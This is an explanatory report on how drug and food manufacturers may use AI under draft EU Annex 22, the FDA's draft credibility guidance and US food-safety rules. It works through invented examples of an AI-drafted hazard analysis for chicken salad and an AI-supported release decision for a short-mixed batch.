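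The principle that AI may assist the accountable person but not replace them cannot mean that no machine ever decides about a single unit. Gaddam's list of decisions that AI should not make includes "product rejection", which, taken literally, would forbid the camera from rejecting a pack on its own. But there would be little point in the camera if a person had to confirm every decision, and factories have long used simpler machines, such as metal detectors and checkweighers, that push packs off the line without human approval.

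Human responsibility for a decision can mean that a person decides what the machine must detect and how often it may be wrong. In a hypothetical batch of 200,000 vials, 200 are cracked. A camera that catches 98% of the cracked vials and passes 99% of the good ones will miss four cracked vials and discard 1,998 good ones. A stricter setting might miss only one cracked vial but discard about 6,000 good ones. Somebody has to choose between those settings, weighing patients' safety against cost and perhaps against a shortage of the medicine. Under the draft, a process expert defines the acceptance criteria and the company approves them before testing.

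A person still decides whether to release the batch. If the camera normally rejects 1% of vials but rejects 8% today, each rejection may be correct and the batch may still have a serious problem. The quality unit or QP has to find out what happened at the filling line before releasing the vials that passed.

This reasoning does not extend easily to software that closes short mixing deviations by itself. Experts can label thousands of vials as cracked or sound and then count the camera's errors. Whether losing four minutes of mixing matters depends on the product, the ingredient and when the mixer stopped, and a plant may have only a handful of comparable cases. A sensible version of the principle would let software apply a criterion that an accountable person has set and tested, and require a person to judge whenever there is doubt that the criterion fits the case.

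### By risk

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft issued on 7 January 2025, concerns AI that produces information to support a regulatory decision about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug or biological product, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. The draft covers manufacturing but not food, and does not exclude any type of model.

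The draft's test is whether a model's output is credible for a specific "context of use", meaning a defined job in a defined setting. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, describes a seven-step process. The company defines the question to answer, defines the model's role, assesses the model risk, plans the tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs.

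Model risk combines model influence, which is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. IFPMA notes that both terms also appear in an American engineering standard for assessing computer models.

To see how they work together, suppose that the drink powder is a drug and the plant has a model that predicts, from the mixer's speed and power readings, whether the vitamin D is evenly spread. (The example is invented.) The company might use it in three ways:

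- **Instead of laboratory tests.** The prediction is the only evidence about the vitamin D, so its influence is high. A wrong answer could send out tubs with a harmful dose, so the consequence is high too. The model risk is high, and the company would need strong evidence, including tests on batches where the mixer stopped early.
- **Alongside laboratory tests.** Staff also test powder from ten places in the mixer, and a bad result from any of them stops the release whatever the model predicts. The consequence of a wrong release is unchanged, but the model has less influence, so the model risk is lower.
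- **To schedule maintenance.** The same model tells engineers when the mixer needs a service. The prediction may decide the date by itself, but a mistake usually costs an unnecessary visit. The model risk is low as long as nobody uses the prediction to judge a batch.

A rule based only on the type of model would treat all these uses alike. Draft Annex 22 avoids this by also considering the purpose, through the word "critical". The risk approach is more precise, but it relies on the company's own description of how much the AI influences a decision. The company may describe a batch record summary as having little influence because the manager also has the other 150 pages, but late on a Friday the manager may read only the summary. The company will then have rated the risk as low and tested the tool lightly because it relied on a human check that did not take place.

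The FDA's guidance was still a draft when Drapeau cited it in August 2026, and there has been no sign of a final version since. Even a final version would not have the force of law. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Readers looking for updates will find the agency's AI documents listed under "Super Intelligence", the term that a presidential order told federal agencies to adopt (FDA, 2026).

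### Four uses under the three rules

The rules are consistent on easy cases but conflict on some common ones. The risk column below applies the FDA draft's two factors even to uses outside the draft's scope.

| Use of AI | By task (Gaddam) | By type of model (draft Annex 22) | By risk (FDA draft's factors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot drafts a training summary from an approved SOP | Suitable, if someone reviews it | Allowed where non-critical, with a qualified person responsible | Usually low |
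| Language model summarises a batch record before release | Suitable as a summary, but a person must decide on release | Excluded if the use counts as critical | High if the reviewer relies on it, lower if they read the record |
| Frozen, deterministic camera model rejects cracked vials | Forbidden on a literal reading | Allowed after testing | High, so it needs strong evidence |
| Language model closes minor deviations by itself | Forbidden where it determines the cause | Excluded if the use counts as critical | High influence; the consequence depends on the deviation |

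How all three rules apply to the batch summary depends on what the reader does with it, and none of them requires the reader to open the record. Gaddam's list is the least useful of the three for the camera because it does not separate a verdict on one vial from a decision about the batch. But it is the only one a food plant could adopt without a machine learning specialist.

### The dispute over excluding language models

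The consultation on Annex 22 ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). At a meeting with regulators in February 2026, industry associations asked for more flexibility, including the possible use of generative AI in critical applications under "a robust risk-based framework". The regulators took no position, but they warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context, and that companies remain responsible for complying.

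IFPMA calls the draft's wording very prescriptive and restrictive. It points out that the EU annexes count as regulation, not just guidance, and that other countries may adopt this annex through PIC/S. It would rather adapt existing rules and add new ones only for hazards those rules don't cover. It considers factories a "safe space" for AI because GMP already controls them tightly and their data is mostly not personal or medical.

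The point about personal data is correct but does not answer the inspectors, who are worried about bad medicine rather than leaked records. IFPMA is more persuasive when it objects that regulators may demand more of software than of people who do the same work. But it concedes that human oversight can erode, and that staff may be especially ready to accept a language model's human-like output. This weakens the case for a risk-based rule, which would probably depend heavily on that oversight.

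Drapeau thinks randomness gets too much attention. Drug makers already manage variable processes, such as potency tests that use living cells, and people, who may answer the same question differently on different days. He thinks the deeper problem is that four of the draft's own controls work for a small classifier but are hard to apply to a language model.

The first requirement is independent test data, so the company must show that nobody used the test cases to build the model. This is hard to show for a language model, because its developer may have trained it on a large part of the web and the company cannot inspect the training data. If that data included a near-identical deviation report, a good score may reflect memorization rather than skill. The company could reduce this problem by testing on its own unpublished records, provided the supplier has not trained the model on them.

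The draft calls for records of which features in the data led to a classification, and mentions SHAP and LIME, two techniques that estimate how much each feature contributed. For a camera inspection, the result might be a heat map showing that the model reacted to a crack rather than a reflection. A language model can write a convincing explanation of why it rated a deviation as minor, but that explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the rating.

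Confidence scores are meant to catch doubtful cases. When a well-calibrated classifier gives a score of 60%, the company knows that a person should check the result. A language model's probabilities are for the next piece of text, so a fluent false statement can score very highly and pass a threshold based on them.

The last of the four is control over changes. A manufacturer that uses a model through a supplier's online service may not know when the supplier changes the model or its hidden instructions, or that earlier tests no longer apply as a result. Running a fixed version of the model on the company's own servers would largely solve this problem, but it would do much less for explanations and confidence scores.

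Drapeau also complains that the draft requires every kind of model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, when most organisations have never measured how often their own reviewers are wrong. Without that measurement, neither industry nor inspectors can show whether a language model is as good as the staff.

He concludes that companies should assess the person, the system, its version and the task together, since none of the technical controls takes over accountability for the decision. (He advises companies on this kind of qualification, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.) The draft's clauses on monitoring human reviewers where a company has tested the model less already lean towards this approach. But his four objections also help to justify the exclusion, because if ordinary controls cannot show that a language model is reliable, regulators need other evidence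 before they allow its use in critical decisions.

### What EMA is considering

Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, told O'Connell (2026) in a May 2026 interview for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafting group had yet to decide whether the text could move away from distinguishing between deterministic and probabilistic models. The text might instead address a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and how a company could reduce the risks. That would bring the EU closer to the FDA's approach.

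EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* event page lists the questions, which were largely about guardrails, the technical safeguards that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. EMA asked how reliably guardrails stop fabricated data, how they keep working after an update, and what human oversight is still necessary with them in place. It also asked whether there are critical decisions "where no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient".

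That last question matters most for the accountable person. If the answer is yes, the final annex could name decisions for which language models still may not be used, however well a company tests them. If the answer is no, a manufacturer could in principle qualify a language model for any supporting task, and the manufacturer's own risk assessment would matter much more.

EMA invited academics, other regulators and experts nominated by industry to its Annex 22 workshop. But *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from the European drug industry federation EFPIA and two professional societies, PDA and ISPE, as the leads for all six topics. These speakers know the factories, but their organizations' members would also benefit from a looser rule. EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report, but none seems to have appeared yet.

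The timetable for Annex 22 has slipped slightly. In February, EMA expected to publish the final version by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a fourth-quarter target for giving the European Commission a final text. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data steering group, put publication in early 2027. Both dates are possible if the Commission needs a few months after receiving the text. On 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft.

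Annex 22 is still a draft, so its exclusion of language models is only a proposal. A manufacturer that uses one for a critical task today does not breach the annex, but it must still satisfy existing GMP rules, including Annex 11, and be able to defend the decision at an inspection.

### Agents

The word "agent" does not appear in the draft, although suppliers are already selling agents to drug companies. Drapeau argues that the draft covers them indirectly. An agent built on a language model is generative, one that learns during use is dynamic, and one that may do the same task in different ways is probabilistic. Any of these properties would keep an agent out of critical applications.

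When an agent performs ten steps in a row, it is harder to say where a critical application begins. Opening a deviation record, finding similar cases and filling in a form may all count as non-critical, but if the agent then changes the deviation's status to "closed", that change can affect whether a batch ships. The draft's rule for non-critical work makes a person responsible for checking that outputs are suitable. This makes sense for a document that someone can read before it is used, but an agent's output may be an action that takes effect before anyone checks it.

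A company could keep approval as a separate human step by setting software permissions so that the agent can propose a classification but cannot close a record or release a batch. Drapeau advises anyone running an agent near a batch record to identify what it does, which decisions it influences, which parts of it can change, where a person reviews its work and who is accountable when it is wrong.

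### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex I covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing. Neither annex mentions the manufacture of medicines or food, so the oversight requirement probably does not apply to a tool that summarises batch records or drafts a hazard analysis. It could apply to software that a company uses to monitor and evaluate employees, which might include a system that scores how well reviewers check AI drafts.

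The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to IntuitionLabs, a software and consulting firm. IFPMA says the Act needs further interpretation to clarify how it applies to drug makers. In June 2026, EMA's data steering group asked Commission staff to report on how the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, might affect medicines regulation.

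## Hazard analysis from an AI draft

When a tool such as FoodReady's produces a hazard analysis as a finished table, the PCQI has to work out which rows to trust.

This example uses an invented plant that makes chilled, ready-to-eat chicken salad. The plant buys cooked, diced chicken, mayonnaise, celery and ground black pepper, mixes them cold, and packs the salad in tubs with a 14-day shelf life. It doesn't heat the food, so bacteria that get into the salad will probably still be there when someone eats it.

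The FDA's rule, 21 CFR 117.130, requires a plant to identify the known or reasonably foreseeable hazards in each type of food it makes, evaluate them, and decide which need a preventive control. The plant must put the analysis in writing even if it finds that none do. A chicken salad sold wholesale would normally come under the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) because of the amount of cooked poultry in it. The USDA's rule, set out in eCFR's *Hazard Analysis and HACCP Plan*, similarly requires a plant to control a hazard if a prudent business would do so, either because the hazard has occurred before or because there is a "reasonable possibility" that it will. The example follows the FDA's rule, which describes the evaluation in more detail and covers most other chilled salads.

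### Describing the product and the process

*Enhancing Food Safety in Supply Chains* (2024) lists the twelve steps of the Codex method. In the first five, which come before the hazard analysis, the business assembles a team, describes the product, identifies who will eat it, draws a flow diagram and checks the diagram on site. The USDA rule requires the diagram and the FDA rule doesn't, though it is hard to analyse a process without one.

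A language model can do most of the writing. Given the recipe and shelf life, it will produce a product description and a process diagram from receiving through mixing, filling and labelling to chilled storage. A columnist in Food in Canada, who tried ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini with students on an imaginary apple juice, suggests naming the ingredients and the type of hazard in the prompt. A question about microbes in factory-made hot dogs with ground chicken, water, spices, sodium phosphate and sodium nitrite gets a better answer than one about the risks in hot dogs.

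Someone then has to walk the line with the diagram in hand, which Codex recommends doing during all stages and hours of operation. In the salad plant, the walk might show that the evening shift keeps leftover salad and blends it into the next morning's first batch, a practice food makers call rework. Rework gives bacteria more time to grow, and a model is unlikely to include it in the diagram unless somebody mentions it. The manager also knows that a third of the tubs go to a hospital caterer, so some of the people eating the salad are already ill.

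### Listing the hazards

The plant must consider biological, chemical (including allergens) and physical hazards. According to FDA guidance on the rule, these hazards can come from the ingredients, the process or the building.

A language model is probably most useful at this step, because regulators and universities publish many worked examples. Dairy Food Safety Victoria, an Australian regulator, has complete hazard tables for an invented brand of milk. The University of Massachusetts offers a sample plan for cookies but warns that a real facility is "highly unlikely" to be able to use it without significant changes. A model trained on such material can list the usual hazards of a chilled salad in seconds, including some that a tired team might forget.

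For the chicken salad, a plausible AI draft (invented and shortened) would look like this:

| Source | Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Control needed? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooked chicken | *Salmonella* that survives cooking | High | Medium | Yes | Supplier must prove that its cooking works |
| Mixing and filling | *Listeria* from the plant | High | Medium | Yes | Regular cleaning and monthly swabs |
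| Storage | Growth of bacteria | High | Medium | Yes | Keep at 5°C or below |
| Mayonnaise | Egg, an allergen | High | High | Yes | Declare egg on the label |
| Mixer and filler | Traces of other allergens | High | Low | No | Recipe contains no other major allergen |
| Black pepper | *Salmonella* | High | Low | No | Supplier heat-treats the pepper |
| Mixer | Metal fragments | Medium | Medium | Yes | Metal detector after filling |

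A reviewer experienced in chilled foods would find few hazards missing from the list, but the likelihoods and the reasons need much more work.

### Judging severity and likelihood

For each hazard, the plant must assess how severe the illness or injury would be and how probable the hazard is without preventive controls. Information about severity is mostly public. *Listeria* infections, for example, are rare but can kill, especially older people, and can end a pregnancy. An AI draft can be as accurate about this as one written by a microbiologist. The plant has to add who eats the food, and for this salad that includes hospital patients.

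Likelihood depends much more on local facts. A sample worksheet from California's agriculture department (CDFA) rates how likely corn for animal feed is to contain aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. The justification begins with how the corn arrives and whether the climate where it grew suits the mould.

Language models seem to struggle with this kind of detail in other industries too. *SAFARI* (2026), a test of hazard analysis for cars, found that models often identified the main malfunction but left out the bend in the road, the slippery surface or the surrounding traffic. They also frequently misjudged whether the driver could avoid the harm. Car makers calculate a hazard's safety class from three ratings, so one wrong rating can change the class, just as one wrong "low" in the salad draft is enough to turn a "yes" into a "no".

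A PCQI could find the mistake in the pepper row without leaving the office. The draft rates *Salmonella* as unlikely because the supplier heat-treats the pepper, but heat treatment is itself a control, and the FDA's rule requires the plant to judge the hazard as if no controls were in place. The hazard therefore needs a control, which the supplier may apply, but the plant must verify that it does. Unlike the FDA's rule, Codex lets a team take its basic hygiene programmes into account when judging likelihood, and a model trained on both kinds of plan may well mix the two approaches.

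### Three facts missing from the draft

On Tuesdays and Thursdays the plant uses the same mixer and filler for an apple and walnut salad. The draft dismisses other allergens because the chicken salad recipe contains none, but walnut left in the filler could end up in a tub whose label doesn't mention nuts, and a customer with an allergy could die. The likelihood without controls is high, so the decision changes from "no" to "yes".

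The GMP part of the rule already requires the plant to clean food-contact surfaces as often as necessary to prevent such cross-contact (eCFR). If the plant names walnut as a hazard that needs a control, it also needs a specific procedure, with checks and records. On days when it makes both salads, the plant might make the chicken salad before the walnut salad, take the filler apart for cleaning afterwards, and test the surfaces for nut residue before the next run.

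Fourteen months ago, a swab from the drain under the filler tested positive for *Listeria*. Staff cleaned the drain, but it tested positive again two weeks later. Every swab since has been negative. eCFR's *Title 21* (2024) classes *Listeria monocytogenes* as an environmental pathogen, meaning one capable of "surviving and persisting" in a plant. The plant must evaluate such pathogens regardless of the swab results, because the salad is exposed before packing and no later step kills them.

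The draft has "yes" in this row, so a reviewer who checks only the yes-or-no column would pass it. But monthly swabs are a weak response to a drain that has tested positive twice. The team might swab the drain and the underside of the filler every week during production, repair the floor around them, and stop staff from hosing the drain at high pressure, which can spray bacteria onto equipment. It should also decide in advance what to do with that day's tubs if a swab is positive. Since *Listeria* can grow in a refrigerator, the team may want to reconsider the 14-day shelf life, at least for the hospital.

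**The pepper supplier.** In the spring the purchasing department switched to a cheaper supplier, whose specification describes the pepper as cleaned and ground, with no heat step. *Salmonella* can survive for months in dry spices, and the plant mixes the salad cold. *Salmonella* in the pepper therefore needs a control under any reading of the rule, and the plant currently has none.

The plant can buy treated pepper and verify the supplier's process, or treat the pepper itself. A certificate with a negative test result would be poor evidence for the same reason that testing 100 tablets provides little evidence about a batch of 2 million. Someone must also decide what to do with the tubs that already contain the new pepper.

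These facts are missing because nobody supplied them, though better software could find some. A tool with access to the plant's swab results and production schedule might well find the facts about the drain and the walnuts. But the pepper specification might be attached to an email that nobody in food safety received.

Telling the tool everything relevant also has a limit, because a manager who thinks to mention the walnuts has already spotted the hazard. It may be more useful to have the tool ask questions, such as what else runs on the line or which suppliers have changed this year. Diemert and Weber proposed something similar for engineers in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), with the model suggesting lines of inquiry to a human analyst. They thought even a wrong answer could help by exposing an assumption the analyst had never written down.

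### Justifying each decision

Every row of the hazard analysis needs a defensible reason, including the rows marked "no". If a plant has decided that no hazard is reasonably likely, the inspector should ask for the documents supporting that decision and record a violation if there are none, according to *Frequently Asked Questions at the Food Safety Regulatory Essentials Training*, a training document for USDA inspectors. The format matters less. A plant may keep the layout of an AI draft, because the *Guidebook for the Preparation of HACCP Plans* (2021), from USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), offers forms but doesn't require anyone to use them.

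Answering a question in April 2026, the same agency said that chatbots and AI search results may help a plant find possible scientific support for its HACCP system, but the plant must review the actual study or guideline, evaluate it and keep it on file (FSIS, 2026). The agency recommends support that identifies the product studied, the hazard, the expected reduction, the necessary conditions, the steps that achieve the reduction and how to monitor them. It also said that a chatbot cannot meet the training requirement for the person who develops a meat or poultry HACCP plan.

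Suppose the salad plant wants to justify its 14-day shelf life, and a chatbot cites a paper on *Listeria* in egg salad. The PCQI has to check that the paper exists, then compare its recipe, acidity and storage temperature with the plant's. If the egg salad was much more acidic than the plant's chicken salad, *Listeria* may have grown more slowly in it, and the paper would not justify the shelf life even though it is genuine.

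Some of the papers cited in an AI draft won't exist. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested models on neurocritical care and found fabrication rates of 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. The rate for DeepSeek-V3 was much lower, roughly 8% judging by the relative risks in the paper. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* gave GPT-5 a postgraduate exam in orthopaedics. It scored higher than senior trainees on average, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some given with correct answers. Neither test involved food, and tools that search the literature may do better. Still, a PCQI who knows that a decision is right shouldn't take that as evidence that the reference cited for it is real.

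### Scores for AI-written food safety documents

The most direct evidence comes from two bulletins in which Janna Verburg-Hamlett, a food safety specialist at University of Idaho Extension, evaluated ChatGPT's work. In *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?* (Verburg-Hamlett, 2024), she had the chatbot write a hazard analysis for raw milk, a GMP policy and a cleaning procedure for a mixer. She later wrote that some of the results were promising while others "fell significantly short", but she still thought chatbots saved time for people who know their flaws.

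In the second bulletin, *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?* (February 2026), Verburg-Hamlett used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. She gave it one prompt for each of three documents and scored each section of the result. The rubric awards 1 point for correct, 0.5 for potentially misleading and 0 for incorrect, though she also gave scores of 0.75.

The supplier questionnaire scored 5.75 out of 7, or 82.1%. It includes a question about allergen controls, but none about whether the supplier runs allergens on shared lines or stores them in the same building. It also has no question about heat treatment, although the requested HACCP plan summary might show that this step is missing. A salad plant could get reassuring answers to every question from its new pepper supplier and still not learn about these hazards.

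The pest control programme scored 7.75 out of 9, or 86.1%. It places rodent bait stations both outside the plant and along its inside walls, and monitoring blocks in production areas. Verburg-Hamlett calls the indoor placements critical inaccuracies because, she says, bait stations and blocks belong only outdoors and only live traps should go inside. She gave that section half a point. The FDA's rule doesn't mention bait stations, but it allows pesticides in a plant only with precautions that protect the food.

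The expert, who was looking for errors, gave full marks to the section on regulations, where ChatGPT had cited 21 CFR 117.35(c) for "maintenance of plant grounds and pest exclusion". In the eCFR, that paragraph covers pest control, and the requirements for the grounds are in a different section. The mistake is small, but she did not mention it.

The internal audit policy scored highest, with 10.75 out of 11, or 97.7%. (The bulletin misprints the total as 10.) The policy is also the most generic of the three documents. Verburg-Hamlett asked only for a policy because she thought an audit checklist would be too plant-specific for a chatbot to write.

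The three documents were each generated once and graded by one person who knew that a chatbot had written them, with no human-written documents for comparison. GPT-4o is also well behind the models available in December 2026, which may no longer recommend placing bait indoors. The allergen question is a different kind of error because a newer model might write a better questionnaire but would still lack information about what the supplier runs on its lines until someone asked.

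A larger study, *Can ChatGPT Reflect Professional HACCP Judgments?* (Konstantinidi, Stavropoulou and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 90 professionals in Greece, mostly from catering and hotels, and gave the same questions to GPT-4.1. Its design cannot fully answer the question in its title. The professionals and the model rated the barriers to HACCP, its benefits and the usefulness of AI from 1 to 5. For each question, the researchers ran the model 30 separate times in each of five roles: consultant, production worker, manager, auditor and academic.

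The model's average rating was 4.51, against 4.31 for the professionals. Their ratings of the benefits of HACCP were close, but the model gave higher ratings to most of the barriers, such as cost and a lack of specialist consultants. The only barrier it rated lower was the time that paperwork takes. On the AI questions, the model averaged 4.39 and the professionals 4.12. The widest gap among those questions was on whether language models can support HACCP decisions, which the model rated higher.

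These results don't measure whether GPT-4.1 can analyse a hazard. A model could match every professional's opinion about staff turnover and still fail to identify the walnuts as a hazard. Konstantinidi and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that language models can do HACCP tasks independently, and they call for tests on realistic cases with expert answers. Only five of the 90 respondents were production or kitchen staff, so the survey also provides little information about the views of the people most likely to know about leftover salad.

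### Newer models and other fields

Nobody seems to have published a test in which a 2026 model and a team of food safety experts analyse the hazards at the same plant and a third party compares their lists. Tests in other fields give some idea of what the results might be.

In the oldest study, which examined hazard analysis directly, Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3, 78 questions about three versions of a water heater and marked every word of its answers as useful, useless or wrong. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and an error in 59%. As the heater became more complicated, the share of wrong words rose from about 11% to 36%. Those rates are far out of date, but whether today's models also do worse on more complicated systems is worth testing in food, because a real plant is much more complicated than a water heater.

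Newer models differ greatly in how often they invent facts. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up names of microbes, with instructions to answer "NA" for unfamiliar species. GPT-5 wrongly described the made-up microbes 2.5% of the time and GPT-5-nano 0.5%, while a small Llama model did so 92% of the time. Given these differences, a plant that buys drafting software should ask which model it runs on if it doesn't know.

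The best recent models can do very well on general questions. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* examined 24 answers from each of five models. Clinicians found no factual errors in the answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking, but found errors in nine of those from DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each gave one inaccurate answer, with an error that was moderate in Gemini's case and minor in Grok's. Advice about pancreatitis resembles the part of a hazard analysis that draws on public knowledge, such as what *Listeria* does to people, much more than it resembles deciding what to do about a particular drain.

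### Why an average says little about the worst error

The misplaced bait lowered the pest control programme's score by half a point out of nine. If Verburg-Hamlett had given that section zero, the score would have dropped only from 86.1% to 80.6%. In this kind of percentage score, a missing phone number and poison in a production area are both counted simply as lost points.

The problem is worse for a hazard analysis. Suppose one draft has 40 rows, of which 39 are perfect and one wrongly dismisses *Salmonella* in the pepper. It scores 97.5%. A second draft gets every decision right but explains eight of them vaguely, loses half a point for each, and scores 90%. The plant would be much safer with the second draft.

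High accuracy per row also gives less protection than it appears to. If each of 40 decisions has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is about 45% (0.98^40), so more than half of such drafts would contain at least one wrong decision. Most of those errors might be harmless, but the accuracy rate doesn't show how many are.

Scoring each row of a draft can also miss hazards that the draft left out, because they have no row to score. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) used language models to turn food safety regulations into structured specifications that software developers can test against. The models left out clauses, invented content and merged separate requirements. The paper considered omissions the most consequential, because a product can pass every test in the specification and still break the rule that the model left out. Reviewers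 find invented content more easily, partly because they expect it.

A better test would count dangerous errors separately. *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* did this with advice for patients with cirrhosis, a liver disease. Four models each answered 36 simulated cases. Three reviewers assessed all 144 responses without knowing which model had written each one. They scored how well each response followed the guidelines, and separately recorded whether it contained any major error and whether it might cause harm.

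A food version could give each model the files of a realistic plant, with a walnut run in the production schedule, an old positive swab in the laboratory records and an untreated spice in a supplier's specification. Experts would agree beforehand on which omissions could kill someone. Human teams should get the same files, because Drapeau's point about unmeasured human error applies to hazard analysis too.

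## Product release and deviation decisions with AI support

Unlike a hazard analysis, which covers every batch a plant makes to the same plan, a release decision concerns one batch that already exists. It can therefore draw on that batch's production record, its laboratory results and a list of what went wrong. The drink plant's quality manager must decide whether this evidence justifies selling several thousand tubs of powder that was mixed for four minutes less than required.

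### From batch record to release

If the powder is a medicine in the United States, production staff fill in the batch record as they work, entering the quantity of each ingredient, the start and stop times and the equipment readings. The laboratory tests samples and compares the results with the specification. The quality unit checks that the record is complete, that somebody has explained and assessed each deviation, and that the results are within limits, then approves or rejects the batch. A Qualified Person (QP) in the EU needs much the same evidence before certifying a batch.

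The US rule on record review (21 CFR 211.192, eCFR) requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained discrepancy, including a yield outside the set limits. If a recipe should produce at least 970 kg of powder and the plant gets 930 kg, someone must find out whether powder was spilled or an ingredient was left out. The investigation must also cover other batches that may have the same problem. Outsourced Pharma's *2024 Trends In FDA Observations For Sterile Drug Manufacturers* ranks 211.192 as the second most cited rule in inspections of sterile drug plants that year.

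In a published answer about unusually high waste, the FDA separates the cause of the waste from its consequences for product quality. The same distinction helps with the mixer. The laboratory could show that the vitamin D is evenly spread before anyone knows why the mixer stopped, and proving that the timer failed wouldn't settle whether it is. The manager needs the laboratory's result to judge these tubs, and the engineer's finding to protect the next batch or to check the last six batches if the same timer controlled them.

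Laboratory results "within limits" may not show whether the vitamin D was mixed evenly. If the laboratory combined powder from several tubs into one sample, it measured an average. If half the tubs held 4 micrograms per serving and the other half 16, the combined sample would show 10, the amount on the label. To find out whether the mixing was adequate, someone has to test tubs from the start, middle and end of filling separately.

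Medical gases are a small exception to the rule that review comes before release. When a supplier fills containers at a delivery site, the quality unit has one business day after the fill to review the record, according to CustomsMobile's copy of 21 CFR 213.192.

### Supplements and meat

If the powder is a dietary supplement, the early stop requires a material review and disposition decision. FindLaw's *What quality control operations are required for a material review*, which reproduces 21 CFR 111.113, lists five triggers: a missed specification, a departure from the master manufacturing record (including any step staff did not complete), an unexpected event that may adulterate the product, a calibration problem that may have affected quality, and a returned product.

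The rule also requires quality control personnel to reject the supplement if the deviation has led or could lead to adulteration, unless they approve a treatment, an adjustment or reprocessing to correct it. The same applies when a batch misses a specification, according to CustomsMobile. The summary's phrase "no impact on product" therefore has legal consequences. If it is right, the tubs can ship, but if the short mixing could have left too much vitamin D in some of them, the manager must reject the batch or approve a correction, such as emptying the tubs and mixing the powder again.

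eCFR's *Under this subpart F, what records must you make and keep?* sets out what the record of this decision must contain. It must identify the deviation, describe the investigation into its cause, evaluate the effect on quality, and explain what the company did with the product and how it will prevent a recurrence. A language model can write a plausible paragraph under each of those headings before anyone has opened the mixer's control panel.

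US meat and poultry plants carry out a pre-shipment review under 9 CFR 417.5(c). According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, the plant must check that the product's records are complete, that the process met every critical limit and, if it missed one, that staff took the right corrective action, including proper disposition of the product.

According to the Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Establishment Review of Product Production Records* (1998), the rules do not prescribe how a plant reviews its production records. A plant could therefore use software for part of the review. In a plant that cooks beef patties, a program could easily spot that nobody entered an oven temperature at 2 p.m. A person would then have to look for other evidence that the oven was hot enough, such as its automatic temperature chart, and decide what happens to the patties cooked at that time.

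### Findings and decisions

AI tools can now help at nearly every point between the record and the decision. In each case the tool supplies a finding, which may be right or wrong, and a person still has to decide what to do about it. For the mixer, the two might look like this:

| Task | A finding the tool might supply | What the accountable person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the batch record | One deviation: the mixer stopped early | Whether the full evidence supports release |
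| Flag exceptions | Mixing time 16 minutes, minimum 20 | What the short mixing means for these tubs |
| Find similar past deviations | Nine earlier stops on the same mixer | Whether those cases resemble this one in ways that matter |
| Propose a risk class | Low | How much investigation the deviation needs |
| Propose a root cause | Faulty timer | Whether the evidence supports this and excludes other causes |
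| Propose a CAPA | Replace the timer | Whether this will prevent another early stop |

Arif Azad, who directs engineering validation at Pfizer, sets the same limit in Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) calls this "supervisory mode" and describes it as common in batch release and deviation management.

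Official use of AI still seems limited. Anderson, in *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation*, reported an August 2026 poll of an online audience in which 16% said their organisation used AI or automation in GMP documentation with formal governance and human review. Another 28% were piloting limited, low-risk uses. Unofficial use may be wider. *Your Quality Team Is Already Using AI To Draft Compliance Documents*, a column in Pharmaceutical Online, reports that quality teams already use general chatbots for deviations without validating them through documented tests of whether they suit the job.

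### Reading the record

In *From Paper to Structured JSON*, Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova (2026) cite an industry estimate that a reviewer needs roughly three hours for one batch record. They work for MasterControl, a quality software company, and built a system that turns scanned records into structured data. The system splits a record into chunks, uses a language model to convert several at once, merges the results and checks them for gaps and contradictions. The team tested it on three real records of 15 to 66 pages.

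The system scored 100% on calculations, units and conditional instructions. Its step accuracy, which requires every field and note to be correct and attached to the right step, was only 75% to 83%. Common problems were handwriting over printed text, local abbreviations and tables that continued across pages.

Operators often record problems by hand. The only sign of the mixer's early stop might be a time scribbled in the margin of a paper record, which a tool could miss even if it copied every calculation correctly. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the system has trouble with records of more than 150 pages and with deviation accounts that span several chunks.

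The paper compares the hours that manual review takes with the minutes its system needs. These are different jobs, because the system converts a record into data while a reviewer judges whether the batch is acceptable. The system does flag passages where its confidence is low, which helps if the reviewer then checks the original page.

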